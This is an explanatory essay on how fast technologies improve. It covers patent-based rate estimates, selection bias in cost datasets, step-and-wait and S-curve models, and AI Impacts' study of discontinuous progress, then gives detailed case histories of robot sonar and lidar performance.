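The measured domains cover less than 15% of US patents, because few technologies have long performance records. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee tried to fill this gap. They sorted about five million US patents, granted between 1976 and 2015, into 1,757 domains. The patents in each domain share two labels, one from a US classification system and one from an international system.

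Next, they calculated how central the patents in each domain are. A patent is central if many chains of citations between other patents pass through it. Fields with central patents may improve faster because they can borrow more from other fields. The researchers used 30 technologies with measured rates to fit an equation linking improvement to average centrality $X$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Apart from a statistical correction, it is

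$$k = \exp(6.22X - 4.97)$$

An increase of 0.1 in centrality multiplies the estimated improvement rate by about 1.9.

The average estimated rate is 19% a year, and 82.7% of the domains are below 25%. Only 201 of the 1,757 domains exceed 36.5%, the rate that Singh and colleagues use for integrated circuits. More than half of those 201 are in computing and communications, a category with 174 domains. The twenty fastest domains all involve software, and the slowest include candles, clothes hangers, towing hitches and hammocks.

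These figures suggest that Moore's law for chips is a poor guide to how fast most other technologies improve. They don't show whether those technologies improve exponentially, because the method assumes that they do. For hammocks, for example, the equation calculates a single constant rate from the centrality of their patents, without measurements of their performance over several decades. It would also give a constant rate for a technology that had improved in one step or stopped improving altogether.

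The estimated rates are also rough. Triulzi and Magee compared estimates from an earlier version of the method with the measured rates for the 30 technologies. Nine of the estimates are wrong by more than a factor of two, and those for the six slowest technologies are all too high. The estimate for electronic computation is three times the measured rate, while the one for genome sequencing is less than half. The software estimates are even less certain. The highest, for managing computer networks, is 229%, more than three times the rate of the fastest technology that the researchers used to fit the equation. That would mean performance rises almost tenfold every year.

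The study's tables list the 50 largest domains, the 20 fastest and the 20 slowest. None of these domains covers sonar, lidar, satellite positioning or inertial sensors, and the researchers restrict access to the complete *Dataset for article- Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2021). Its estimates would be a weak substitute for measurements anyway, because an error of a factor of two can turn a doubling time of seven years into three and a half.

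### Which technologies leave a long record?

Technologies that kept improving are probably more likely to appear in these datasets. Nagy and colleagues accepted a series only if it had cost and production figures for at least ten consecutive years and the product stayed comparable throughout. A product that manufacturers abandoned after six years could not qualify. The researchers argue that errors in many independent series should be random and largely cancel out. That argument applies to measurement errors, but excluding failed products biases every result in the same direction.

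Most of the series also came from earlier publications on how costs fall with experience, and people who write about falling costs tend to pick products whose costs fell. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is not representative of technologies in general.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), a study of forecast errors, shows the effect of one such choice. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, because they wanted to study only technologies that were improving. The 13 included crude oil, petrol, corn and nuclear electricity. Some of the others had records of only about ten years, so they may have improved too slowly for the test to detect. Differences between technologies are clear over longer periods. Coal costs about the same as it did in 1890, after inflation, while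 the price of solar panels per watt fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013.

Four-fifths of the original 66 technologies improved, so dropping the rest did not create the pattern. But nobody knows how many other technologies were never included in the database.

AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) found 23 periods of progress, lasting 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus in eleven data series. The group identified these by eye and chose the series as examples, so the counts don't show how common plateaus are. Still, many of the series that Nagy's and Farmer's groups used cover 20 years or less, and can fit entirely inside one period of progress. Much of the chemical data, for example, comes from a book published in 1972, so it doesn't show what happened to prices after the 1973 oil crisis raised the cost of the raw materials for plastics.

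## Does progress come in steps instead?

Many technologies improve in steps when we look at them year by year. If the steps bring similar percentage gains at fairly regular intervals, they still produce exponential growth over decades, as Intel's generations of chip-making equipment did. Whether progress is stepped or smooth therefore matters most for short forecasts and for technologies whose steps are large and rare.

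### A model of steps and waits

In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) studied 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer monitors, printers, data storage, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology they recorded the best product on sale each year by a single measure, such as lumens per watt for lamps or watt-hours per kilogram for batteries. Their data contain 804 observations, each of one technology in one year.

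Two of the researchers, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, had already collected data this way in a 2005 paper. In related work, they describe how gas-discharge lamps stagnated for almost 20 years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. Then a large improvement put gas-discharge lamps ahead again. Neither an exponential nor a single S-curve fits a long pause followed by a sudden gain.

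The 2012 paper therefore introduced a model called Step And Wait. One part predicts the size of a technology's next step, and the other predicts how long it will be until that step. A forecaster can repeat the two predictions to project a series of steps and waits as far into the future as they like.

The step submodel combines a technology's own history with the history of the others. Without any extra variables, its prediction for the size of the next step reduces to

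$$\hat{J} = \frac{cJ_0 + n\bar{J}}{c + n}$$

Here $J_0$ is the typical step across all the technologies, $\bar{J}$ is the average of the $n$ steps that this technology has taken so far, and $c$ is a constant estimated from the data. Suppose the typical step is 0.6, $c$ is 2, and a young technology has taken two steps averaging 0.2. The model predicts a next step of 0.4, halfway between 0.2 and 0.6. After ten steps averaging 0.2, it would predict 0.27, because the technology's own record now counts for more. For a technology that has taken no steps yet, the model predicts the typical step.

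The wait submodel does the same with the time between steps. Step sizes are in natural logarithms, so a step of 0.4 multiplies performance by about 1.5.

Both submodels can also use extra variables: the year the technology appeared, its order of entry into the market, the number of competing technologies, the number of steps so far and the average wait so far. Newer technologies tended to have larger steps and shorter waits. Technologies with more competitors tended to have smaller steps and longer waits. The researchers suggest that this is because rival technologies divide a limited supply of money and scientists.

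### The five-year test

Sood and colleagues withheld the last five years of data, 2005 to 2009, and forecast them from the earlier years to compare Step And Wait with other models. To make the comparison fair, they also fitted versions of the exponential and the S-curves to all the technologies at once, and these versions could use the same extra variables as Step And Wait. They shifted every curve to pass through the last known data point, so errors could come only from the change predicted after that point.

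| Forecasting model | Median error without extra variables | Median error with extra variables |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| No change | 0.24 | not applicable |
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The errors appear to be expressed as natural logarithms, like the step sizes. If so, a typical exponential forecast without extra variables was off by a factor of about 1.6, and a typical Step And Wait forecast with extra variables was off by a factor of about 1.14.

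Predicting no change worked almost twice as well as the plain exponential. This is weaker evidence against the exponential than it seems, because the five-year test period was short for these technologies. Half of them had an average predicted wait of 4.5 years or more between steps, so the test period often contained one step or none.

Suppose a technology doubles in a single step every six years. If a forecast begins just after a step, predicting no change will be exactly right for the next five years, while the exponential will be too high every year. If the forecast begins just before a step, the exponential will do better. After sixty years the technology will have improved 1,024-fold, and the exponential will never have been off by more than a factor of two. The success of "no change" therefore shows that a long-run growth rate is a poor guide to the next few years, not that the technologies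 had stopped improving.

Step And Wait's lead also looks smaller in the paper's results for individual technologies. With the extra variables, it beat the exponential on 13 of the 25 and lost on 12. If we average the errors instead of taking the median, the two models are nearly equal, at 0.41 for Step And Wait and 0.42 for the exponential.

Step And Wait was most accurate for technologies that changed little. It had no error for five of them, including copper cable and optical disks, almost certainly because it predicted no step and none occurred. But it did not predict the largest improvements. Step And Wait and the exponential model were both off by a factor of about four for LED lamps, and Step And Wait did worse than the exponential on laser printers and optical fibre.

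The ranking also depends on how error is measured. When the researchers divided each error by the technology's level, Step And Wait and the exponential both had an error of 7% with the extra variables, while predicting no change had an error of 6%. The test is good evidence that pauses are common, but weaker evidence that anyone can predict when they will end.

### How much of the staircase comes from the definition?

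Sood and colleagues count any improvement in the best product on sale as a step, "however small". By this definition, every technology that people sell as finished products must improve in steps. The best monitor resolution on sale, for example, stays the same until somebody releases a sharper monitor, though engineers may be making steady progress in the laboratory meanwhile. The useful question is how large the steps are and how much time passes between them.

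The table shows the paper's results for six technologies, with logarithms converted to ordinary factors and percentages. Dividing the average predicted step by the average predicted wait gives a long-run growth rate, which we can compare with the rate from an exponential fitted to the same data.

| Technology | Average step | Average wait | Yearly growth from steps | Yearly growth from exponential |
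|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic disks | × 1.4 | 1.25 years | 32% | 36% |
| Optical fibre | × 8.9 | 1.9 years | 219% | 55% |
| LCD monitors | × 1.6 | 3.3 years | 16% | 23% |
| LED lamps | × 1.4 | 3.6 years | 9% | 14% |
| Ordinary batteries | × 1.4 | 5.7 years | 6% | 6% |
| Incandescent lamps | × 1.1 | 19.7 years | 1% | 2% |

The two methods give nearly the same rate of improvement for batteries and magnetic disks. Their rates for optical fibre differ widely, so its steps must have been too irregular for either rate to be reliable.

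The researchers conclude that Moore's law does not generalize across markets, but their evidence is mainly about the speed of improvement. They compare each technology's doubling time with the 18 months of Moore's law and the 13 months of Kryder's law, a claim about how much data fits on a given area of a magnetic disk. Almost all the technologies improved much more slowly, and even magnetic disks took 28 months to double. As the improvement rates in the previous section suggest, a technology can fall far short of those rates and still improve exponentially.

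David Rosenthal, who works on the economics of long-term data storage, replied to the paper in the blog post *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW* (2013). Rosenthal's own work assumed that disks improve along a smooth exponential, so the question was whether to abandon that assumption. Magnetic disks turned out to be an outlier, with by far the shortest waits of the 25 technologies and some of the smaller steps. On a logarithmic chart their history is close to a straight line. The growth rate is 0.28 from the steps and 0.31 from the exponential, which are the 32% and 36% in the table. (Rosenthal's post swaps the two numbers.)

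Rosenthal also points out that people who store data care about bytes per dollar, while Sood and colleagues measured bytes per square inch. They left cost out of the study and list this among its limitations. At one shop in 2013, the cheapest 4-terabyte drive, the newest type, cost 6.7 cents per gigabyte, while the cheapest 3-terabyte drive cost 4.3 cents. The new drive increased capacity but did not lower the best price per byte. Each generation of disks starts expensive and gets cheaper for years, so the price per byte can fall fairly smoothly even though capacity rises in steps.

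*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) measures how concentrated improvement is over three-year periods that begin with an advance in the best available performance. On average, the initial advance accounts for 79.3% of the improvement over the three years, measured in logarithms. If technologies had improved by the same percentage once a year, each period would contain three gains and the share would be a third. The result supports the view that gains come in bursts, though three years is too short to tell whether the bursts follow an exponential trend over decades.

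### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

Single products and designs often level off, and yet the technology as a whole keeps improving because another design replaces them. Suppose that three designs, A, B and C, each follow a logistic curve:

$$q = \frac{L}{1 + \exp(-0.6(t - t_m))}$$

Here $L$ is the ceiling and $t_m$ is the year in which the design reaches half of it. Design A has a ceiling of 10 and reaches half of it in year 5. Each later design has a ceiling ten times as high as the previous design's and reaches its halfway point ten years later.

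| Year | Design A | Design B | Design C | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 15 | 10 | 50 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 20 | 10 | 95 | 47 | 95 |
| 25 | 10 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 30 | 10 | 100 | 953 | 953 |

The best available performance, which engineers call the envelope of the curves, rises tenfold every ten years, or about 26% a year, but growth within each decade is uneven. Performance almost doubles between years 5 and 10, as design A nears its ceiling, then grows more than fivefold between years 10 and 15, as design B takes over. Someone who tracked only design A would conclude by year 15 that progress had ended. Tracking design B as well might have shown it gaining on A well before it took the lead in year 11.

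The envelope is exponential only because each ceiling is ten times the last and the designs arrive at regular intervals. If the ceilings were 10, 20 and 30, the best performance would grow roughly linearly. If each new design took twenty years instead of ten, growth would slow to about 12% a year. If nobody invented design C, performance would stay at 100.

Particle accelerators, which physicists use to smash particles together, did progress in steps. *Big and Small* (2010) describes how each type improved exponentially until it reached a ceiling and a new type replaced it. The best performance across all types rose by a factor of ten billion in the 60 years from 1930. This averages 47% a year, faster than the growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

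Christopher Magee's research group makes a similar argument about technology in general. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* reviews earlier studies that found S-curves and argues that the flattening was local or temporary. In Clayton Christensen's data on individual components, performance levelled off at particular firms. In Rebecca Henderson's study of the optical equipment that positions patterns on chips, the flattening did not last. Magee's group therefore tracks the best performance any firm has achieved, and describes its long-term path as an exponential with random variation around it.

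This is a good reply to people who see one product level off and announce the end of a technology, but a weaker one to Sood and colleagues, who also recorded the best product from any firm and still found long waits between improvements. Magee's group uses only record-breaking data points, which makes pauses less visible, so it could reasonably describe a technology as a noisy exponential when Sood's group would describe the same technology as a staircase.

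The envelope may not keep rising, either. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, notes that a large S-curve can consist of a series of smaller ones. If designs D and E followed in our example, with ceilings of 2,000 and 2,200, the thirty years of exponential growth would turn out to be the early part of one large S-curve. We could not have predicted this from the table.

### How often does progress jump far ahead?

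A step can return a technology to its trend after a pause or carry it far beyond the trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked only for the second kind. The group measures jumps in years ahead of trend and calls a jump large if it is a hundred years or more.

This criterion excludes many of the steps that Sood and colleagues count. Suppose a technology has been doubling every ten years, then pauses for thirty years, then improves eightfold overnight. AI Impacts would record no jump, because the technology has only returned to its old trend. It would need to improve sixteenfold to be ten years ahead. Both studies can be right if steps are common but jumps well ahead of the trend are rare.

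AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of sudden progress, partly by asking on social media and offering a bounty. It investigated 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress, 39 of them large. But many of the trends were so sparse or erratic that almost any new data point would have looked surprising, so AI Impacts judged by eye which jumps clearly broke an established trend and called those robust. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Six of them appear below.

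| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ship | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
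| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

The other four were the Pyramid of Djoser, a second transatlantic telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge and the first intercontinental missile.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump. These jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in an average trend. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Even so, it found no jump of ten years or more in the energy of particle accelerators, the strength of chess programs or the capacity of telecommunications. Penicillin, a famous breakthrough, did not produce one in deaths from syphilis either.

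### What causes a jump, and what follows it?

Some jumps happen because gradual progress crosses a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains the first transatlantic flight this way. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, but could not fly nearly far enough to cross an ocean. Aeroplanes then improved in both speed and range. By the time one could cross the Atlantic nonstop, it was about four times as fast as the best liner.

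A chart of Atlantic crossings therefore shows a sudden jump, while a chart of aeroplane speeds would show years of growth. Grace thinks the similar jump with intercontinental missiles could have been predicted, because rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds and a missile had to travel very fast to cross the ocean. In such cases, a forecaster learns more from the new technology's trend than from the record it breaks.

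Other jumps depended on what people wanted to build. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous known record was around one mile, but it was inaccurate and its barrel wore out quickly. Grace suggests such a gun may have been possible for some time before Germany wanted one to frighten Parisians. Robot sensors have had sudden improvements of both kinds, from a new lidar design in 2007 and from a change in US government policy on GPS in 2000.

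A technology can show a jump on one measure but not on another. The 1858 telegraph cable took 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful as other explosives of the same weight, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were cheaper for the same explosive power.

AI Impacts found many more jumps in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. Including less certain jumps, trends in product features averaged 4.6 each, and the other trends averaged 0.7. One likely reason is that a designer can push a single feature to an extreme by giving up others. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years.

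A jump by itself is also weak evidence about what will happen next. Egyptian builders went from the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser to a pyramid of 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. In superconductors, by contrast, progress sped up. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should consider that the old growth rate may no longer apply.

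## What limited sonar as a robot sensor?

The main limit on sonar is the speed of sound, which better electronics cannot change. A typical sonar sensor on sale in 2026 takes readings no faster and reaches no farther than one from the 1980s. Yet the maps robots made with sonar improved greatly between 1984 and the early 1990s, mostly because of better software. Laser scanners then took over most of the mapping.

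### A rangefinder from a camera

Robot builders got their first cheap rangefinder from the camera industry, much as AI developers later got graphics processors from video games. Polaroid had developed the unit to focus its SX-70 Sonar OneStep camera using ultrasound, which is sound above about 20 kHz (20,000 cycles a second), too high for people to hear. In Byte's *High Resolution Graphics* issue (1980), the electronics columnist Steve Ciarcia recalls that he considered taking a camera apart for the unit, then found that Polaroid sold it separately.

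Polaroid's kit cost $125 and included a circuit board and two transducers. Each transducer was a gold-plated foil disc, 38 millimetres across, that worked as both loudspeaker and microphone. The kit measured distances from 0.9 to 35 feet (about 0.3 to 10.7 metres). Each pulse was a chirp of four frequencies between 50 and 60 kHz, because an echo at a single frequency might cancel itself out.

By the mid-1990s, sonar was the most common way for indoor robots to measure distance, and the Polaroid unit appeared in more robotics research than any other. Carnegie Mellon University's *Occupancy Grids in 1984* calls sonar ideal for detecting obstacles but difficult to use for mapping. A robot can avoid a collision if it knows only that something is close, but to draw a map it also needs to know the direction.

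### Waiting for the echo

Sound travels through air at about 343 metres a second at room temperature. To measure a distance $d$, the pulse has to go out and back, which takes

$$t = \frac{2d}{c}$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound. For an object 10 metres away, this is 20/343 seconds, or about 58 milliseconds. An ordinary sensor must wait that long before it sends another pulse, or it could mistake a late echo of the first pulse for an early echo of the second. One sensor can therefore take at most about 17 such readings a second, however good its electronics are.

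Engineers had almost reached this limit by the 1980s. Micromint's *POLAROID 6500 SERIES SONAR RANGING MODULE PID #615077*, a data sheet for a later version of the unit, specifies at least 80 milliseconds between pulses, or at most 12.5 readings a second. At the module's full range of 35 feet, the speed of sound allows about 16 readings a second. If the reading rate had doubled every two years, like transistor counts on chips, it would have reached that limit in about nine months.

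The wait matters more when a robot carries many sensors. A ring of 24 sensors fired one at a time needs 1.4 seconds to measure out to 10 metres in every direction, and a robot moving at walking speed covers well over a metre in that time. Firing several at once is faster, but one sensor may pick up another's echo. By 1995, researchers had software that rejected these stray echoes, which let a ring of twelve sensors complete a scan in under 100 milliseconds, although each sensor still had to wait just as long for its own echo.

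The speed of sound also changes with temperature. If the air warms by 17 °C and the robot doesn't correct for it, a measurement of 10 metres will be wrong by about 0.3 metres.

### Wide beams and mirror-like walls

The Polaroid sensor's beam was about 30 degrees wide. At 10 metres, an echo could therefore come from anywhere along an arc more than 5 metres long. The width depends on the wavelength $\lambda$ of the sound and the diameter $D$ of the transducer. For a flat, round transducer, the main beam ends at an angle $\theta$ from its centre line, where

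$$\sin\theta = 1.22\,\frac{\lambda}{D}$$

At 50 kHz, the wavelength is 6.9 millimetres, so a 38-millimetre transducer has a main beam about 25 degrees wide. Engineers can narrow the beam with a larger transducer or a reflector, but 24 of either take up a lot of space on a robot. They can also narrow it by raising the frequency, which shortens the wavelength.

Air absorbs high-frequency sound more strongly than low-frequency sound. Fierce Sensors' *Choosing an Ultrasonic Sensor for Proximity or Distance Measurement* gives formulas for the maximum absorption across all humidities: $0.01f$ decibels per foot up to 50 kHz, and $0.022f - 0.6$ from 50 to 300 kHz, where $f$ is the frequency in kHz. Every 10 decibels of loss leaves a tenth of the power. At 50 kHz, absorption on the round trip to a wall 10 metres away can reach 33 decibels, which leaves about one part in 2,000. The beam also spreads,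 which weakens the echo further.

The table applies both formulas to a 38-millimetre transducer. The last column gives the distance at which absorption alone would weaken the sound by the same 33 decibels.

| Frequency | Beam width | Greatest absorption | Distance for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 kHz | 52° | 0.8 dB per metre | 20 m |
| 50 kHz | 25° | 1.6 dB per metre | 10 m |
| 100 kHz | 13° | 5.2 dB per metre | 3.1 m |
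| 200 kHz | 6° | 12.5 dB per metre | 1.3 m |

Quadrupling the frequency from 50 to 200 kHz makes the beam a quarter as wide but cuts this distance by about 87%. Sensors sold in the 1990s had the same trade-off. Massa Products sold a 26 kHz sensor that reached 9.1 metres but needed a horn to narrow its beam from 35 degrees to 15. The company's 215 kHz sensor had a 10-degree beam without a horn but reached only 61 centimetres.

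Smooth walls cause a different kind of error. A surface reflects sound like a mirror when its bumps are much smaller than the wavelength, here 6.9 millimetres, as they are on a painted wall. If the pulse hits such a wall at a slant, it bounces away from the robot. The sensor may then detect nothing, or it may detect an echo that has bounced off several walls and report a distance that is much too long. The error is dangerous because the robot may register open space where there is a wall.

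### Making a map from vague readings

Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes, roboticists at Carnegie Mellon, found a way to combine many vague sonar readings into a fairly precise map. *High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar* (Moravec and Elfes, 1984) describes what researchers now call an occupancy grid. The grid divides the floor into small square cells and records the evidence that something occupies each one.

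Suppose a sensor measures 3 metres. The cells in the beam closer than 3 metres are probably empty, because an object there would have returned an earlier echo. At least one cell on the arc 3 metres away is probably occupied, but the reading doesn't show which. After the robot moves, new beams cross the old arc from other directions, and some show that parts of it are empty, which leaves fewer places where the object could be.

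The 1984 program kept separate scores for "empty" and "occupied". Moravec and Blackwell (1991), in *Learning Sensor Models for Evidence Grids*, describe a later version that uses a single probability and updates it with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If $p$ is the probability that a cell is occupied, and $r$ is the probability that a new reading would give on its own, starting from even odds, then

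$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1 - p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1 - p_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{r}{1 - r}$$

Suppose a cell starts at even odds and three readings each favour "occupied" by 70 to 30. Each reading multiplies the odds by 70/30, or about 2.33. After three readings the odds are 12.7 to 1, so the probability that the cell is occupied is 12.7/13.7, or about 93%. If a fourth reading favours "empty" by 70 to 30, the probability falls to 84%. When a program stores the logarithm of the odds, each update is a single addition, which suited the slow computers of the time.

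The formula assumes that the readings are independent, and Moravec and Blackwell admit that they assume this "dangerously". If a robot stands still and the same misleading echo returns ten times, the formula counts it as ten separate pieces of evidence and raises the probability from 50% to 99.98%, when it should rise only to about 70%.

Still, the method worked well in a cluttered laboratory. Moravec and Elfes mounted a ring of 24 Polaroid sensors on a robot called Neptune. Their program could map a thousand square feet from a few hundred readings in less than a second of computing, and place objects to within a foot. Neptune crossed a cluttered 30-foot room using less than a minute of computer time, while the group's fastest camera-based system needed 30 to 60 seconds for every metre.

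Better algorithms also sped up the comparison of two maps, which a robot can use to recognise a place it has visited. The simplest method tried every possible shift and rotation and compared every cell, which took "a good fraction of an hour" on the group's VAX computer. Comparing only the occupied cells cut this to a few minutes. Starting with coarse versions of the maps and refining the best match cut it to under a second. If the first method took half an hour, the program became at least 1,800 times as fast on the same machine. Computers that doubled in speed every two years would have needed more than twenty years to produce the same gain.

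### Learning what an echo means

The early grids failed in smooth corridors. Moravec and Blackwell sent a robot down a hallway four feet wide with walls of painted wallboard, and collected 648 readings. About seven in eight came from glancing angles and gave false distances. (Moravec (1998), in *Figure from ROBOT*, puts it more cautiously, saying that more than half the readings from such a run were too long or missing.)

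The program needed a better sensor model, a set of rules for how much each reading should change the probability that each cell around the robot is occupied. The researchers had written the first model by hand from the sensor's specifications. They replaced it with a formula with nine adjustable numbers, such as beam width and how quickly confidence falls with distance. A search program adjusted the numbers, drew a map from the hallway data, compared it with the researchers' correct, handmade map, and kept the changes that improved the match.

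Each map's accuracy was scored in bits, up to a maximum of 578. A map with a probability of 50% in every cell would score zero. The handmade model scored far below zero because it assigned high probabilities to wrong answers. The best learned model scored about 424 with the same sonar readings, so the whole gain came from interpreting them better.

That score may overstate the model's performance, because the researchers measured it in the same hallway where they had trained the model. But the method also worked on new data. Carnegie Mellon University's *Learning Grid Sensor Models* describes a trained model that mapped a longer run in real time. The university also reports that by 1993, a program by Barry Brummitt had used learned sonar models to map 150 metres of corridor. The map showed water coolers and fire extinguishers as bumps, but it curved where the real corridor was straight, because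 the robot's estimate of its own position had drifted.

The search for the nine numbers behind the improvement took several weeks on a workstation and several more days on a parallel computer, but the finished model needed much less computing. Carnegie Mellon University's *Fast, good 2D navigation (20 MIPS)* reports that a workstation running 20 million instructions a second could map and navigate in real time, with a failure about every 1,000 metres. Around 1980, the camera-guided Stanford Cart had blundered every few tens of metres. The two systems had different sensors and routes, so we can't credit the whole difference to software.

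Other researchers got more from sonar by arranging the transducers differently. In the mid-1990s, Kleeman and Kuc's *Mobile Robot Sonar for Target Localization and Classification* described an array that located objects up to 8 metres away to within a millimetre and a tenth of a degree, in still air and after correcting for temperature and humidity. A robot with two receivers can work out an object's direction from the small difference between the echo's arrival times, even if the beam is wide, but it still has to wait for the echo to return.

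### Where sonar remains useful

From the late 1990s, laser scanners replaced rings of sonar sensors for most mapping and position-finding on research robots. A laser beam is narrow enough to give an object's direction in a single reading, and light travels to a wall and back almost 900,000 times as fast as sound. Most walls are also rough compared with the wavelength of light, so they scatter some of it back to the scanner even when the beam hits at a slant. Robots could keep using occupancy grids with laser scanners. Martin and Moravec note in *Robot Evidence Grids* (1996) that researchers had already extended the method from sonar to stereo cameras and other sensors.

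Lasers could not replace sonar in the same way underwater, where light fades over short distances and sound carries far. Underwater sonar improved through a separate advance called synthetic aperture processing. A moving vehicle records the echoes of many pulses, and a computer combines them as if one very long row of receivers had recorded them. In principle, this keeps the detail along the vehicle's path equally fine at any distance. The method requires a lot of computing and a measurement of the vehicle's path accurate to within a fraction of a wavelength.

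In air, ultrasonic sensors remain common where distances are short and sensors must be cheap. Cars use them for parking, and Texas Instruments' *PGA460* (2017) gives 30 to 80 kHz as the usual frequency range for automotive and consumer products. Ultrasound also works in fog and darkness and detects glass, which laser light can pass through. *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, 2026) reports on a sensor meant to help industrial robots work safely around people.

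Sonar can also guide robots too small to carry a lidar. In *Saranga*, Velmurugan, Brush and colleagues (2026) fitted a drone 16 centimetres across with two ultrasonic sensors that use 1.2 milliwatts in total. The propeller noise is stronger than the echoes, so the researchers shielded the sensors and trained a neural network to find patterns across 32 successive measurements. The drone avoided every obstacle in 18 of 20 flights through dense fog and in 17 of 22 flights among sheets of transparent plastic. It only needed to detect obstacles about 1.5 metres away, so echoes returned in less than 9 milliseconds.

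The sensors themselves have changed little in range or speed. SensComp's 2022 data sheet, *6500 Ranging Modules*, still lists a range of 6 inches to 35 feet. The table compares the Polaroid system of the 1980s with the sensor described on Pololu's 2026 product page, *Maxbotix XL-MaxSonar-EZ1 Sonar Range Finder MB1210*.

| Measure | Polaroid system, 1980s | Maxbotix sensor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum range | 10.7 m | 7.65 m |
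| Readings per second at full range | About 10 | 10 |
| Typical current | 100 mA | 3.4 mA |
| Price | $125 for the 1980 kit | $34.95 |

Current draw fell about 29-fold, which matters for a battery-powered robot. US consumer prices have nearly quadrupled since 1980, so the newer sensor costs about a fourteenth as much as the kit in real terms. That works out to a halving time of roughly 12 years. However, the kit also included a second transducer, a display and batteries, and two prices aren't enough to tell whether the fall was exponential.

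## How fast has lidar improved?

The number of points a robot's lidar could measure per second rose more than a hundredfold with one new design in 2007, and has grown much more slowly since. The price of a sensor has fallen by a factor of about 400, but the cheap sensors mostly face forwards, while the expensive one scanned all the way round. Allowing for this difference, the price has fallen by a factor of roughly 80 to 160.

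### From one laser to sixty-four

Early robot lidars were mostly single-line scanners, with one laser, one detector and a spinning mirror that swept the beam across a flat slice of the surroundings. They missed anything above or below that slice, so a robot with a scanner at knee height could drive into a tabletop. Hizook's *Velodyne HDL-64E Laser Rangefinder LIDAR Pseudo Disassembled* describes a single-line model from the manufacturer SICK that cost about $6,000 and measured about 6,000 points a second across 180 degrees.

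Engineers could get a three-dimensional picture by tilting the whole scanner up and down, or by using a prism to split the beam into layers. But *High definition lidar system* (Hall, 2011) points out that a single laser can fire only so many pulses a second. Both methods therefore spread the same number of points over a larger area. When engineers used several lasers with a spinning mirror, the image turned with the mirror, so beams that fanned out vertically in front of the robot lined up horizontally at its side.

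David Hall, who founded the Californian company Velodyne, got round this by spinning the lasers themselves. The company's HDL-64E had 64 lasers, each fixed at its own vertical angle and paired with its own detector, and the whole assembly turned. It covered 360 degrees horizontally and 26.8 degrees vertically. Hall's patent, filed in 2007, gives an output of about one million points a second, and the specifications that Hizook reproduces give 1.33 million. That is about 170 to 220 times the output of the SICK scanner.

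This increase came more from a change in design than from better lasers. The new sensor had 64 lasers instead of one, and each produced between 16,000 and 21,000 points a second, only about three times as many as the SICK scanner's laser. Despite its $75,000 price, the new sensor was also better value, delivering about 18 points a second per dollar, compared with one for the SICK.

According to Velodyne's *HDL-64E Datasheet*, a prototype of the design took part in a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Anyone who knew about the prototype could have expected the jump two years in advance, even though nobody could have predicted it from a chart of earlier scanners.

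### Slower growth after the step

Velodyne's next model was far smaller but measured fewer points per second. GIM International's *Velodyne HDL-32E Lidar Sensor* (2010) reports that it had 32 lasers, measured 800,000 points a second and weighed less than three pounds, compared with almost 29 for the HDL-64E. Output fell by 40%, but output per pound rose nearly sixfold in three years. This may have been the more important advance for small robots that couldn't carry the HDL-64E.

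By early 2024, the Chinese manufacturer Hesai (2024) had announced the AT512, a long-range car sensor that produces 12.3 million points a second. The HDL-64E produced 1.33 million 17 years earlier, so output rose ninefold, doubling about every 5.3 years. The range at which a lidar could detect a dark surface, one that reflects a tenth of the light, rose from 50 metres to more than 300, doubling about every 6.6 years. Both doubling times are much longer than that of Moore's law.

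Lidars that map the ground from aeroplanes have improved more steadily. Roth's *Leica ALS70* reports that the highest measurement rate rose from 5,000 pulses a second in the mid-1990s to 500,000 in 2011, and puts the doubling time at about two years, though the two end points give a figure closer to 2.4. If the rate doubled every two years, the jump from the SICK scanner to the HDL-64E would have taken about 15 years.

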